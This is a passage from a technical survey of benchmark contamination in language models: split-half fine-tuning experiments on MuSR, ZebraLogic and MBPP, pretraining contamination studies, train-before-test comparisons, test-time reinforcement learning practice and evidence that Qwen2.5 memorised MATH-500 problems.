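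The design assumes that training on items in one half gives a model no specific help with particular items in the other. This assumption can easily fail, as it did in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The study put some items from ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, into pretraining data and held others back. Models trained without any ELLie items scored near 0, but those trained on some of them scored above 50% on the held-back items. Many ELLie items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so nearly identical items had ended up on both sides of the split. MBPP also contains near-duplicates, and an evaluator should keep such items in the same half.

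### Results on three benchmarks

The table splits each gain into the three parts defined earlier.

| Training data | Seen | Unseen | Control | Item-specific | Benchmark-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 | | | |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 | 0.6 | 21.9 | −0.6 |
| Innocent suspect's branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 | −0.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
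| **ZebraLogic**, before fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 | | | |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 | −0.6 |
| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 | −0.4 | −8.8 | 0.3 |
| **MBPP**, before fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 | | | |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 14.2 | 8.5 | −6.1 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 11.7 |

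*Accuracy in percent, parts in percentage points. The controls are TrueDetective, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval, in that order.*

Spiesberger and colleagues give standard errors for the MuSR and ZebraLogic halves that match the number of items in the whole benchmark. For the 125 mysteries in each half of MuSR, the usual formula gives about 2.9 points instead of the reported 2.1. For the 500 puzzles in each half of ZebraLogic, it gives about 2.2 instead of the reported 1.6. The MBPP standard errors, about 3.4 points, are correct for 210 items per half. The true errors are somewhat smaller than the formula gives because each item's score is averaged over eight answers.

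The MuSR gain of 21.3 points on unseen mysteries is about five times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Training on exact duplicates raised the score on the seen half by almost the same amount, 21.9 points. Training on a particular mystery therefore made no measurable difference, and the gain came from practice with mysteries of this kind.

Part of this practice was copying the teacher. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and the models it taught in a shorter run reached 86–87%. Models taught by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, reached 81–83%. Olmo 3 may have mostly learned the teacher's way of working through a mystery. If so, that skill might also help with other long stories full of clues, but the control, TrueDetective, is unlikely to show this because Olmo 3 scores close to guessing on it. Scores on five other tests, including BoolQ and HellaSwag, moved by at most 1.4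 points, but these tests consist of short questions and would probably not show better reasoning about long stories either. The evidence that the training transfers within MuSR is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't transfer to other tests.

On MBPP, the item-specific part of the gain from exact duplicates is unlikely to be chance, since it is about three times its standard error. The results for semantic duplicates don't fit the pattern of shallow generalization, because HumanEval gained more than either half of MBPP. One plausible reason is that training on five wordings of each question, with varied solutions and a comment above every line of code, improved the model's general ability to write Python functions. The evidence for a gain on unseen MBPP items is weaker, since 7.2 points is only about one and a half standard errors.

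### Why the logic puzzles behave differently

ZebraLogic follows the pattern only for exact duplicates, and even that result is hard to interpret. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained copies of ZebraLogic puzzles, so many puzzles in the "unseen" half were not new to the model, and its score before fine-tuning already included any gains from those copies. This could shrink the measured effect on both halves.

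Prior exposure doesn't explain why rewritten puzzles brought almost no gain, or why combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes add up. A puzzle about shapes with shuffled and reworded clues also gets a different kind of worked answer from the teacher, which may take the training too far from the test. But accuracy was nearly unchanged after shuffling with substitution (36.0% seen, 36.8% unseen) and after shuffling with rewording (38.0% seen, 36.0% unseen). If the changes do add up, the effect appears abruptly when the third change is added to either pair.

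Some of the duplicates may also be faulty. A wrong Python solution fails its tests, but a language model rewriting a logic puzzle can change "next to" to "to the right of" and leave the puzzle with a different answer or none. A solver program could check that each rewritten puzzle still has exactly one solution.

The training settings also differed between benchmarks, which could partly explain the contrast between them. Training used six passes through the data for MuSR and ten for the other two, and only the MBPP training included a penalty for drifting from the original model.

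### A more realistic dose

A fine-tuning set that consists entirely of duplicates is nothing like the data developers use. In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP items in Olmo 3's training data, about 4 per 10,000 examples for each item. They started from three base models, which had been through pretraining but not fine-tuning, and trained each on three versions of a set of 10,000 examples:

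1. Clean: ordinary fine-tuning examples without duplicates of MuSR.
2. Semantic: the same set, with 500 examples replaced by four reworked versions of each of 125 mysteries.
3. Exact: the same set, with 500 examples replaced by four copies of each of those mysteries.

They scored the models after every pass through the data, with 20 answers per mystery. The table shows the results after ten passes.

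| Model | Half | Before | Clean | Semantic | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

*Accuracy on MuSR in percent.*

Compared with the clean run, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 (p = 0.037), 9.9 for Qwen3 (p < 0.001) and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 (p = 0.009).

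Because each model also has a clean run, we can remove any difference in difficulty between the halves. If S and U are the accuracies on the seen and unseen halves, then:

item-specific part = (S − U after training with duplicates) − (S − U after clean training)

This gives 5.5, 3.3 and 3.9 points for the three models with semantic duplicates, and 22.8, 32.2 and 26.0 with exact duplicates. The Qwen models memorized the exact copies almost perfectly but also improved on mysteries they had not been trained on.

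These results show that the common practice of removing flagged items and recomputing the score can leave the score inflated, even when an evaluator finds every duplicate. In the semantic version of the Qwen3.5 run, dropping the 125 seen mysteries lowers the score from about 76.2% to 74.7%. A model trained without the duplicates scores 63.3% on the same remaining mysteries, so 11.4 points of the gain remain after the removal.

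### How realistic the dose is

The rate comes from beginners' exercises, which people write in great numbers. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, and a dose based on CodeForces, where duplicates are rarer, would have been much smaller.

With 125 mysteries, the duplicates make up 5% of the training set. At the same rate, Olmo 3's full set of 2 million fine-tuning prompts would include 100,000 murder mysteries, or 800 versions of each one. That isn't a natural rate for murder mysteries, though it would be believable for beginners' Python problems. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when one fine-tuning example in 20 closely resembles the benchmark, which could well be true of popular benchmarks.

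The training is also very repetitive, since ten passes over four versions of each seen mystery means the model practises each one 40 times. After five passes, semantic duplicates had not improved Olmo 3's score on unseen mysteries (56.5%, against 57.4% for the clean run), but they had raised Qwen3's by 5.2 points and Qwen3.5's by 12.6. Oddly, Qwen3 had not improved on the seen half by then, even though that half had the duplicates.

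Olmo 3's final gap of 11.4 points is the weakest evidence of the three. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the semantic run rose from 56.5% to 62.4%, but the clean run fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, and that fall accounts for more than half of the gap. The semantic run's final score is 5.0 points above the clean run's score after five passes. The clean Qwen runs improved over the same period, so their comparisons don't have this problem.

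The fall in Olmo 3's score in the clean run also shows how much a score can change without any duplicates. The p-values come from comparing the same mysteries across two trained models, so they reflect variation between mysteries but not between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether a gap of 10 points is typical.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a design with this repetition. The design adds 200 items from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, to general training text and holds back 200 others. It uses five random seeds, pairs each with a clean run that has the same starting point, data order and number of steps, and applies the subtraction above to each pair. The paper also warns against confusing the share of the benchmark in the training data with the share of exposed items in the test. An evaluator can change the share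 of exposed items by choosing which items to score, but measuring the effect of putting more of the benchmark in the training data requires new training runs.

All three base models started near 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects. Some of their gain may come from learning how to approach the task, for example by working through the evidence before naming someone. The clean data contained few if any comparable tasks, so the clean run doesn't separate this from a gain that depends on MuSR's own style. The control again helps little for Olmo 3, but Qwen3 improved modestly on TrueDetective after training on the semantic duplicates, which suggests that at least some of its gain wasn't specific to MuSR.

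### An earlier split with school mathematics

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had seen a similar pattern two years earlier in *DICE*. They split the GSM8K test set into halves of about 660 school mathematics problems. They mixed one half, either copied exactly or reworded by GPT-4, into a general fine-tuning set of 25,000 examples, where it made up about 2% or 10% of the data. They tested the models on both halves and on five other mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B.

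| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GSM8K problems | 4.4 | 5.6 | 27.2 |
| Exact copies, 2% | 26.9 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| Exact copies, 10% | 94.1 | 15.7 | 26.1 |
| Reworded, 2% | 16.4 | 14.3 | 28.0 |
| Reworded, 10% | 29.7 | 30.4 | 24.7 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

With 10% reworded problems, scores rose by 25.3 points on the seen half and 24.8 on the unseen half, and fell by 2.5 on the other tests. This resembles the MuSR result, but the control is better because these models scored well above zero on most of the other tests. Results were much the same for Phi-2, a smaller model, whose score on the unseen half rose from 4.9% to 31.5% while its average on the other tests fell from 21.0% to 19.8%.

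Tu and colleagues conclude that training on data like the benchmark doesn't improve mathematical reasoning in general. Their results support this at 10% but less clearly at 2%. With 2% exact copies, scores on the other tests rose by 5.4 points for Llama 2 and 6.7 for Phi-2, and with 2% reworded problems Phi-2 gained 5.7. The smaller amount seems to have helped with several kinds of word problems, and the larger amount mainly with GSM8K. They trained each model once and report no error estimates, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

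The paper's main purpose was to detect this kind of training. Its method, also called DICE, compares the internal states of a clean and a contaminated model, finds the layer where they differ most, and trains a classifier on that layer. The classifier identified models trained on GSM8K problems almost perfectly, even when the test used problems from the unseen half. It therefore detects practice with the type of problem but can't identify which items a model trained on. The evaluator must also fine-tune reference models with and without contamination, which is a serious obstacle when the suspect model is closed.

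### When the test items enter during pretraining

Newer experiments put test items into pretraining data instead and showed much less transfer. Wei and colleagues pretrained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text plus test items, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. They chose the items and the number of repeats at random, and left other items out.

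Including test items from PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA once in the training data raised accuracy on those items in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on items left out of training did not improve, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy on left-out items fell. WinoGrande items come in pairs with nearly the same sentence and opposite answers, and when the models had memorized one item in a pair, they did worse on the other than on unrelated items.

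Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded MMLU questions, which did not help them answer the originals. The same models could recall personal details from reworded biographies, so rewording doesn't prevent learning in general. However, the MMLU result may be due more to the models than to the duplicates, since even the standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on that much text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

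In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested far heavier contamination. They pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on text with as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies and were nearly perfect at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to at most 0.04%, the level of the uncontaminated models.

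Sampling more randomly from the models had a similar effect. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks its most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from its full range of predictions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but cut those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2. A single sampled token can take a model off a memorized solution, and a model that can't do the mathematics can't recover.

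These studies are compatible with the fine-tuning results because the conditions differ greatly. Schaeffer and colleagues used models that were too small for competition mathematics, so the models could score only by memorizing. In *Hubble*, all the added text, including the biographies and book passages, made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, whereas mysteries made up 5% of the data in the realistic-dose experiment. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test items in pretraining is too little to teach a task. The fine-tuned models started out more capable and got concentrated practice, in some experiments with worked answers from a much stronger model. A developer's fine-tuning data therefore deserve the closest scrutiny for this kind of gain, although the experiments don't isolate which of these differences matters most.

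### Similar texts that brought no gain

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts in its training data that were closest to the benchmark items by cosine similarity. Accuracy on MuSR rose from 66.0% to 68.6% with texts from the supervised fine-tuning data and fell to 65.3% with texts from the reinforcement learning data. MBPP rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that the gains come from duplication rather than similarity alone.

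This seems to conflict with the pretraining experiments in which Kim and colleagues chose text by its vocabulary and BETR chose it by its embeddings. There, benchmark-like text raised scores although very little of it matched any test item. The two kinds of experiment differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Closest non-duplicates | BETR |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Fine-tuning a finished chat model | Pretraining from scratch |
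| Amount of training | Two to three hours on eight GPUs | 140 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Text new to the model | No | Yes |
| Similarity of the chosen texts | At most about 0.40 for MuSR | About 0.5 for the top documents |
| Form of the answers | Written reasoning or code | Mostly a choice between given options |

The two similarity figures come from different embedding models, so 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a closer match than 0.40. The content of the texts is more informative. The closest texts to MuSR included no murder mysteries, and most of the closest non-duplicates for ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles. Training on easy puzzles may teach a model to answer too quickly, which could explain the 14-point fall.

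The model's earlier training on these texts is probably just as important. They came from the data used to turn Olmo 3 into a chat model, so fine-tuning on them again tests whether repetition helps. The pretraining experiments compared models trained on different texts, which is closer to what happens when a developer adds a new dataset.

The fine-tuning experiments could also have missed gains of the size found in pretraining, which were mostly about 2 to 4 points. The change of 2.6 points on MuSR has a standard error of about 4, so it is equally compatible with no effect and an effect of 2 to 4 points. On MBPP, training on the closest non-duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 4.8 points less than training on semantic duplicates did, a difference of about one standard error.

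Closeness to individual questions mattered in pretraining. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, choosing documents very close to at least one benchmark example gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for documents moderately close to many examples. Choosing text by domain was less reliable. Selecting documents that resembled GitHub code gave 52.3% on the same tests, below the 56.0% without selection.

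The split-half experiment provides the strongest evidence against a special role for duplicates. None of the training examples duplicated a mystery in the unseen half, but training on these other mysteries from the same source raised accuracy on that half by more than 20 points. Similarity without duplication was therefore enough, provided that the examples shared the task and the way of solving it. Cosine similarity to the nearest available text did not capture this kind of similarity. Decontamination would catch these training examples only because they match mysteries in the seen half. A developer who wrote 125 new mysteries with the same generator would pass every duplicate check and could expect about the same gain.

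A direct test would be to fine-tune separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of new mysteries from MuSR's generator, detective stories by other writers, or unrelated reasoning problems, with the same teacher writing all the answers. Spiesberger and colleagues generated 250 new MuSR problems with the benchmark's original code, so most of the material for the first group already exists.

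## Comparing models after giving each the same practice

Most of the methods described so far require access to the training data or control over it. Someone comparing two finished models from different developers usually has neither, and can't tell whether the higher score reflects more ability or more practice. Giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, as mentioned earlier, makes their amounts of practice more equal, even if nobody knows how much they differed before.

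Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recount that in the 2010s, researchers routinely fine-tuned every language model on a benchmark's own training set before comparing scores. After GPT-3, researchers mostly switched to putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is easier but gives the model much less practice.

The approach relies on practice having diminishing returns. Suppose p units of practice on a task add 20(1 − e^−p) points to either model's score. Model A had two units during its original training and model B had none, but they are otherwise equal. A direct test puts A ahead by 17.3 points. If both models get one extra unit, the lead falls to 6.4 points. If both get three extra units instead, it falls to 0.9. A difference in ability that practice doesn't affect would remain.

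### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this idea to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They first measured how far newer models were ahead of older ones, using this regression:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute, in arithmetic operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
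- c_e is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing.
- α is the rise in accuracy for each unit of log C above that point.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others.
- θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

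They chose November 2023 because around then developers' reports began to describe practices that may amount to training on the test task. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

At equal compute, newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K (θ = 0.073 and 0.191). The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for three passes. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. After fine-tuning, the difference between newer and older models was only 0.5 points on each benchmark and was not statistically significant.

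After all the models had the same practice, accuracy still rose with compute, and the regression explained more of the variation than before (98.9% on MMLU, up from 94.3%). The older models gained much more from the practice than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer models had already practiced a lot.

Rankings changed considerably after every model had the same practice. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after November 2023. The apparent improvement between the two periods shrank to about a sixth when all models had the same practice.

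Equal compute is only one basis for comparison. Newer models tend to be smaller and trained on more text. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, and the two took similar amounts of compute to train. The regression therefore shows no progress between them, even though the smaller model takes much less compute to run.

### Task practice or memorised answers

Newer models could also have scored higher because more test items had leaked into their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran two experiments that help distinguish such leakage from practice with the task.

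One experiment tried to recreate the gap using only older models. Copies of these models were fine-tuned on the practice data for one pass and compared with the originals. The copies were ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had been. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference. This shows that task practice is enough to produce a gap of about the size seen with newer models, and that the adjustment can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

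The other experiment changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Both usually use cloze evaluation, in which the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. MMLU instead lists the options with letters, and the model has to pick a letter. Newer models had almost no lead on ARC and HellaSwag in cloze form, but a large gap appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format.

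| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

*Difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points. Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant.*

A model that had memorised the answers to ARC questions should assign those answers a higher probability in the cloze version too. The newer models' advantage depended on having to choose a letter, which suggests that it came from practice with multiple-choice questions. Changing MMLU in the other direction, from multiple choice to cloze, reduced the newer models' lead from about 7 points to 0.8. Newer models may therefore have learned no more than older ones trained with the same compute, even though they score higher on a test of knowledge.

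The older models caught up after training on other questions, which could not have taught them the leaked answers. Task practice therefore explains most of the gap better than memorisation does, even if models could recall a memorised answer only when the question appeared with its lettered options. Some individual models may also have memorised test items.

The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. The practice data for MMLU are largely reading comprehension, which could teach a model little of the law or medicine that MMLU covers, but the 600,000 mathematics problems used for GSM8K can teach mathematics. An older model that catches up may have learned a real skill that the newer models already had. Equal practice can remove a difference in ability as well as a difference in familiarity with the test.

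### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If differences in practice distort rankings, different benchmarks should produce more similar rankings once every model has had the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained for five passes at each of three learning rates and used a separate validation set to choose which version to test.

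They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the models had the same practice. Without ties, two benchmarks put (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order, so that share rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

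| Rankings compared | Direct test | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (short factual questions) and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks and prediction of new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

*Average Kendall's τ.*

The last row uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zhang and colleagues computed it on Wikipedia, StackExchange and research papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning also predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. This is evidence that fine-tuning reveals an existing order rather than creating one. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

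A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after practice, up from 70%, and this factor rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that one general factor dominates what models can achieve after adaptation.

That conclusion may depend on the choice of models. They range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest once the models have practiced for it. The averages don't show whether benchmarks rank models of similar size the same way, which matters to someone choosing between two models of about 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with practice, so the results apply to benchmarks where the method works reasonably well.

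Practice can also make a difficult benchmark more informative. In the earlier study, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After practice on 64,000 examples, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, which made the scores of much smaller models worth comparing. An evaluator whose models score near the guessing level on the control benchmark could try the same thing, provided every model gets the practice.

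### Practising on the test questions

Many benchmarks have no training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get around this by having models practise on the test questions without seeing the answers. Their method has two stages, both using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers and makes the better ones more likely:

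1. The model repeatedly answers one question whose correct answer is known, and gets a reward when it is right. This teaches it the format of the task.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and the model gets a reward for agreeing with it.

The single solved example can be essential. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. Repeating one diagnosis was an easy way to make its answers agree, but its accuracy was 25%.

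Wang and Heckel used the method to re-examine claims about reasoning. Many researchers have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and reported large gains. In the published figures, the fine-tuned variants beat the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model went through both stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model outperformed several variants. The same pattern held across four mathematics benchmarks and for a smaller version of the model.

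The exception was the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which learned from answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. They kept a consistent advantage after the practice. Wang and Heckel suggest that a strong teacher model can improve a model's reasoning in a way that task practice alone does not. The tests may understate the advantage, because they cut answers off at 3,072 tokens and models of this kind often write more.

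The 27-point figure probably overstates the effect of practice. The scores before practice come from various papers, while those after it come from a single set-up. Using the same prompts, answer lengths and scoring for every model could have closed some of the gap without any training. In a similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the base model's score on MATH-500 rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5%. The fine-tuned variant fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which may also reflect different test conditions. Testing all the models in the same set-up before practice would separate the effect of practice from that of test conditions.

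However, the Llama base model's score of 0.6% clearly didn't measure its mathematical ability. Regardless of exactly how much practice contributed, a comparison with an unprepared base model is poor evidence that a new training method improves reasoning.

### How much the choice of practice matters

When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Many of the gaps evaluators want to measure are smaller than that variation. With the two-stage method, using a different solved example changed the result by less than 1 point.

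This experiment used one model, so it doesn't show whether the choice of practice set changes how models rank. If a poor practice set lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the ranking stays the same. An evaluator can check whether it does by repeating the comparison with a second practice set.

The amount of practice matters as well. *No Second Run* (2026), a technical report on a new 30-billion-parameter model, describes scores during fine-tuning with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

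s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here b is the score after an initial amount of data N₀, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose one model has b = 50 and k = 4, and another has b = 46 and k = 8. The first leads until both have trained on ten times the initial amount, and the second leads after that. Testing at several points during the practice would show that the second model overtakes the first.

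That model's developers gave the same fine-tuning to 23 checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining and compared their rankings before and after. The rank correlation was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. One checkpoint rose from sixth place to first. From the scores before fine-tuning alone, they might have concluded that pretraining had stopped helping.

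These correlations also reflect other differences. The developers used different sets of benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so the rankings could differ even if practice had no effect. The later checkpoints were within about 1.2 points of one another before fine-tuning, and the developers ran each fine-tuning only once. *No Second Run* itself warns against relying on small differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

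A model that practises on the test questions might improve only on those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 into two random halves of 250 problems each, ran the two-stage method on one half, and tested the models on both. Every model's accuracy was almost the same on the two halves, so the practice carried over to other MATH-500 problems. This check would not reveal a problem that affects both halves equally, such as a model having seen the whole benchmark in pretraining.

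### Test items the model has already absorbed

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong signs that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the model wrote the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2 | 0 |
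| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of problems completed exactly.*

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem's text. Mathematical skill can't explain how the model filled in the missing text. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it answered 2% correctly.

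Several research groups had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, but found that a Llama model improved little or even got worse. Part of Qwen2.5's gain came from learning the answer format, since the usual chat template had lowered the base model's starting score. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to recalling memorised answers.

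Their explanation relies on how GRPO limits the change an update can make to a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit never stops this token from becoming more likely, and random rewards tend to reinforce it. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so random rewards don't reinforce it in the same way. On MATH-500, the model's high-probability tokens include those of memorised solutions.

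Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones did not. They conclude that leaked items, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explain the earlier gains. The partial-problem test is convincing evidence of leakage, but this experiment is weaker support for the claim that leakage explains the gains. Long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems, and the researchers also changed the reward to give partial credit for close answers. New competition problems would have made a better comparison.

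The leak also affects how to interpret Wang and Heckel's results. When a model has memorised an answer, that answer is likely to win the majority vote, so practice on MATH-500 may partly train Qwen2.5 to recall what it has already seen. The base model and its variants share the same pretraining, so the leak doesn't obviously favour any of them, but it could give them all similar scores and hide differences in their reasoning. The Llama comparison and the AIME 2025 results are less open to this objection, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, which is too few to show a small difference.

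In controlled experiments, giving models the same practice didn't remove the effect of leaked test items. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers continued the pretraining of small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For some models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models' advantage over the clean ones could be close to zero. The researchers then gave both groups the same further training, without any test items, and the advantage returned.

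Supervised fine-tuning inflated scores only on the two leaked benchmarks. Training with GRPO also raised scores on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Some of the gain on GSMPlus may be recall, because it consists of altered GSM8K problems, but recall is a less obvious explanation for the gain on HumanEval. Even if a base model shows no sign of inflation, evaluators can't assume that none will appear after either kind of training.

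Practice can also make a model forget test answers it has memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their small contaminated models on MATH's training problems and measured how well the models then predicted the test solutions. Prediction improved for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and got worse for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were forgetting memorised solutions faster than they were learning mathematics. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that long further pretraining can have a similar effect on benchmark answers that researchers had inserted early in a training run.

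Giving each model the same practice corrects for differences in the benchmark-specific part of a gain, one of the three parts described earlier. The effect of practice on the item-specific part is unpredictable, so the comparison also needs test items that none of the models have seen.

### Potential and everyday performance

A score after practice measures what a model can do once someone has adapted it, which Zhang and colleagues call the model's potential. They recommend using this score to choose a model to fine-tune and the direct score to judge whether a model is ready to use.

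A model's scores before and after practice can differ a lot. On the hospital cases, MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 4 billion parameters, scored 69.4% directly and 86% after the two-stage practice. A hospital that uses the model without adapting it should expect something closer to the lower figure, if its cases and prompts resemble the benchmark's. The higher figure is relevant to a hospital that plans to adapt the model, or to a researcher who wants to know whether the model lacks medical knowledge or just practice with the task.

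Adapting every model also takes time. Wang and Heckel timed three approaches for a small Qwen model on GSM8K. A direct test took 19 minutes, the two-stage method took 6.6 times as long, and fine-tuning on the large mathematics collections took about 32 times as long. The two-stage method is unsuitable for writing code because a majority vote can't reliably identify correct programs when their text differs.

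Outsiders can't run this comparison on many commercial models because the developers don't offer fine-tuning or make it difficult. Zhang and colleagues put the responsibility on those developers, which doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare the models now. Solved examples in the prompt are a weak substitute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included five in every MMLU and GSM8K prompt from the start, and the newer models were still ahead by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

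## Holding out by date, by source and by domain

Evaluators can avoid overlap by using test items that differ from the training data. They can require only that the items be new, or also that they come from a source or subject that the training data lack. The table lists the main options, roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Test items | Overlap removed | Overlap left |
|---|---|---|
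| Random items from the same pool | Exact duplicates, if the pool has no repeats | Near copies and equivalents within the pool, and the same style, source and domain |
| New items in the old style | Copies of the old test items | Chance equivalents, and the same format, task type and domain |
| Items dated after training | All copies, including ones the developer doesn't know about | Old problems in new wording, and the same source and domain |
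| Items from unused sources, such as unused code repositories | Familiar names, conventions and authors' habits | The same task type and domain |
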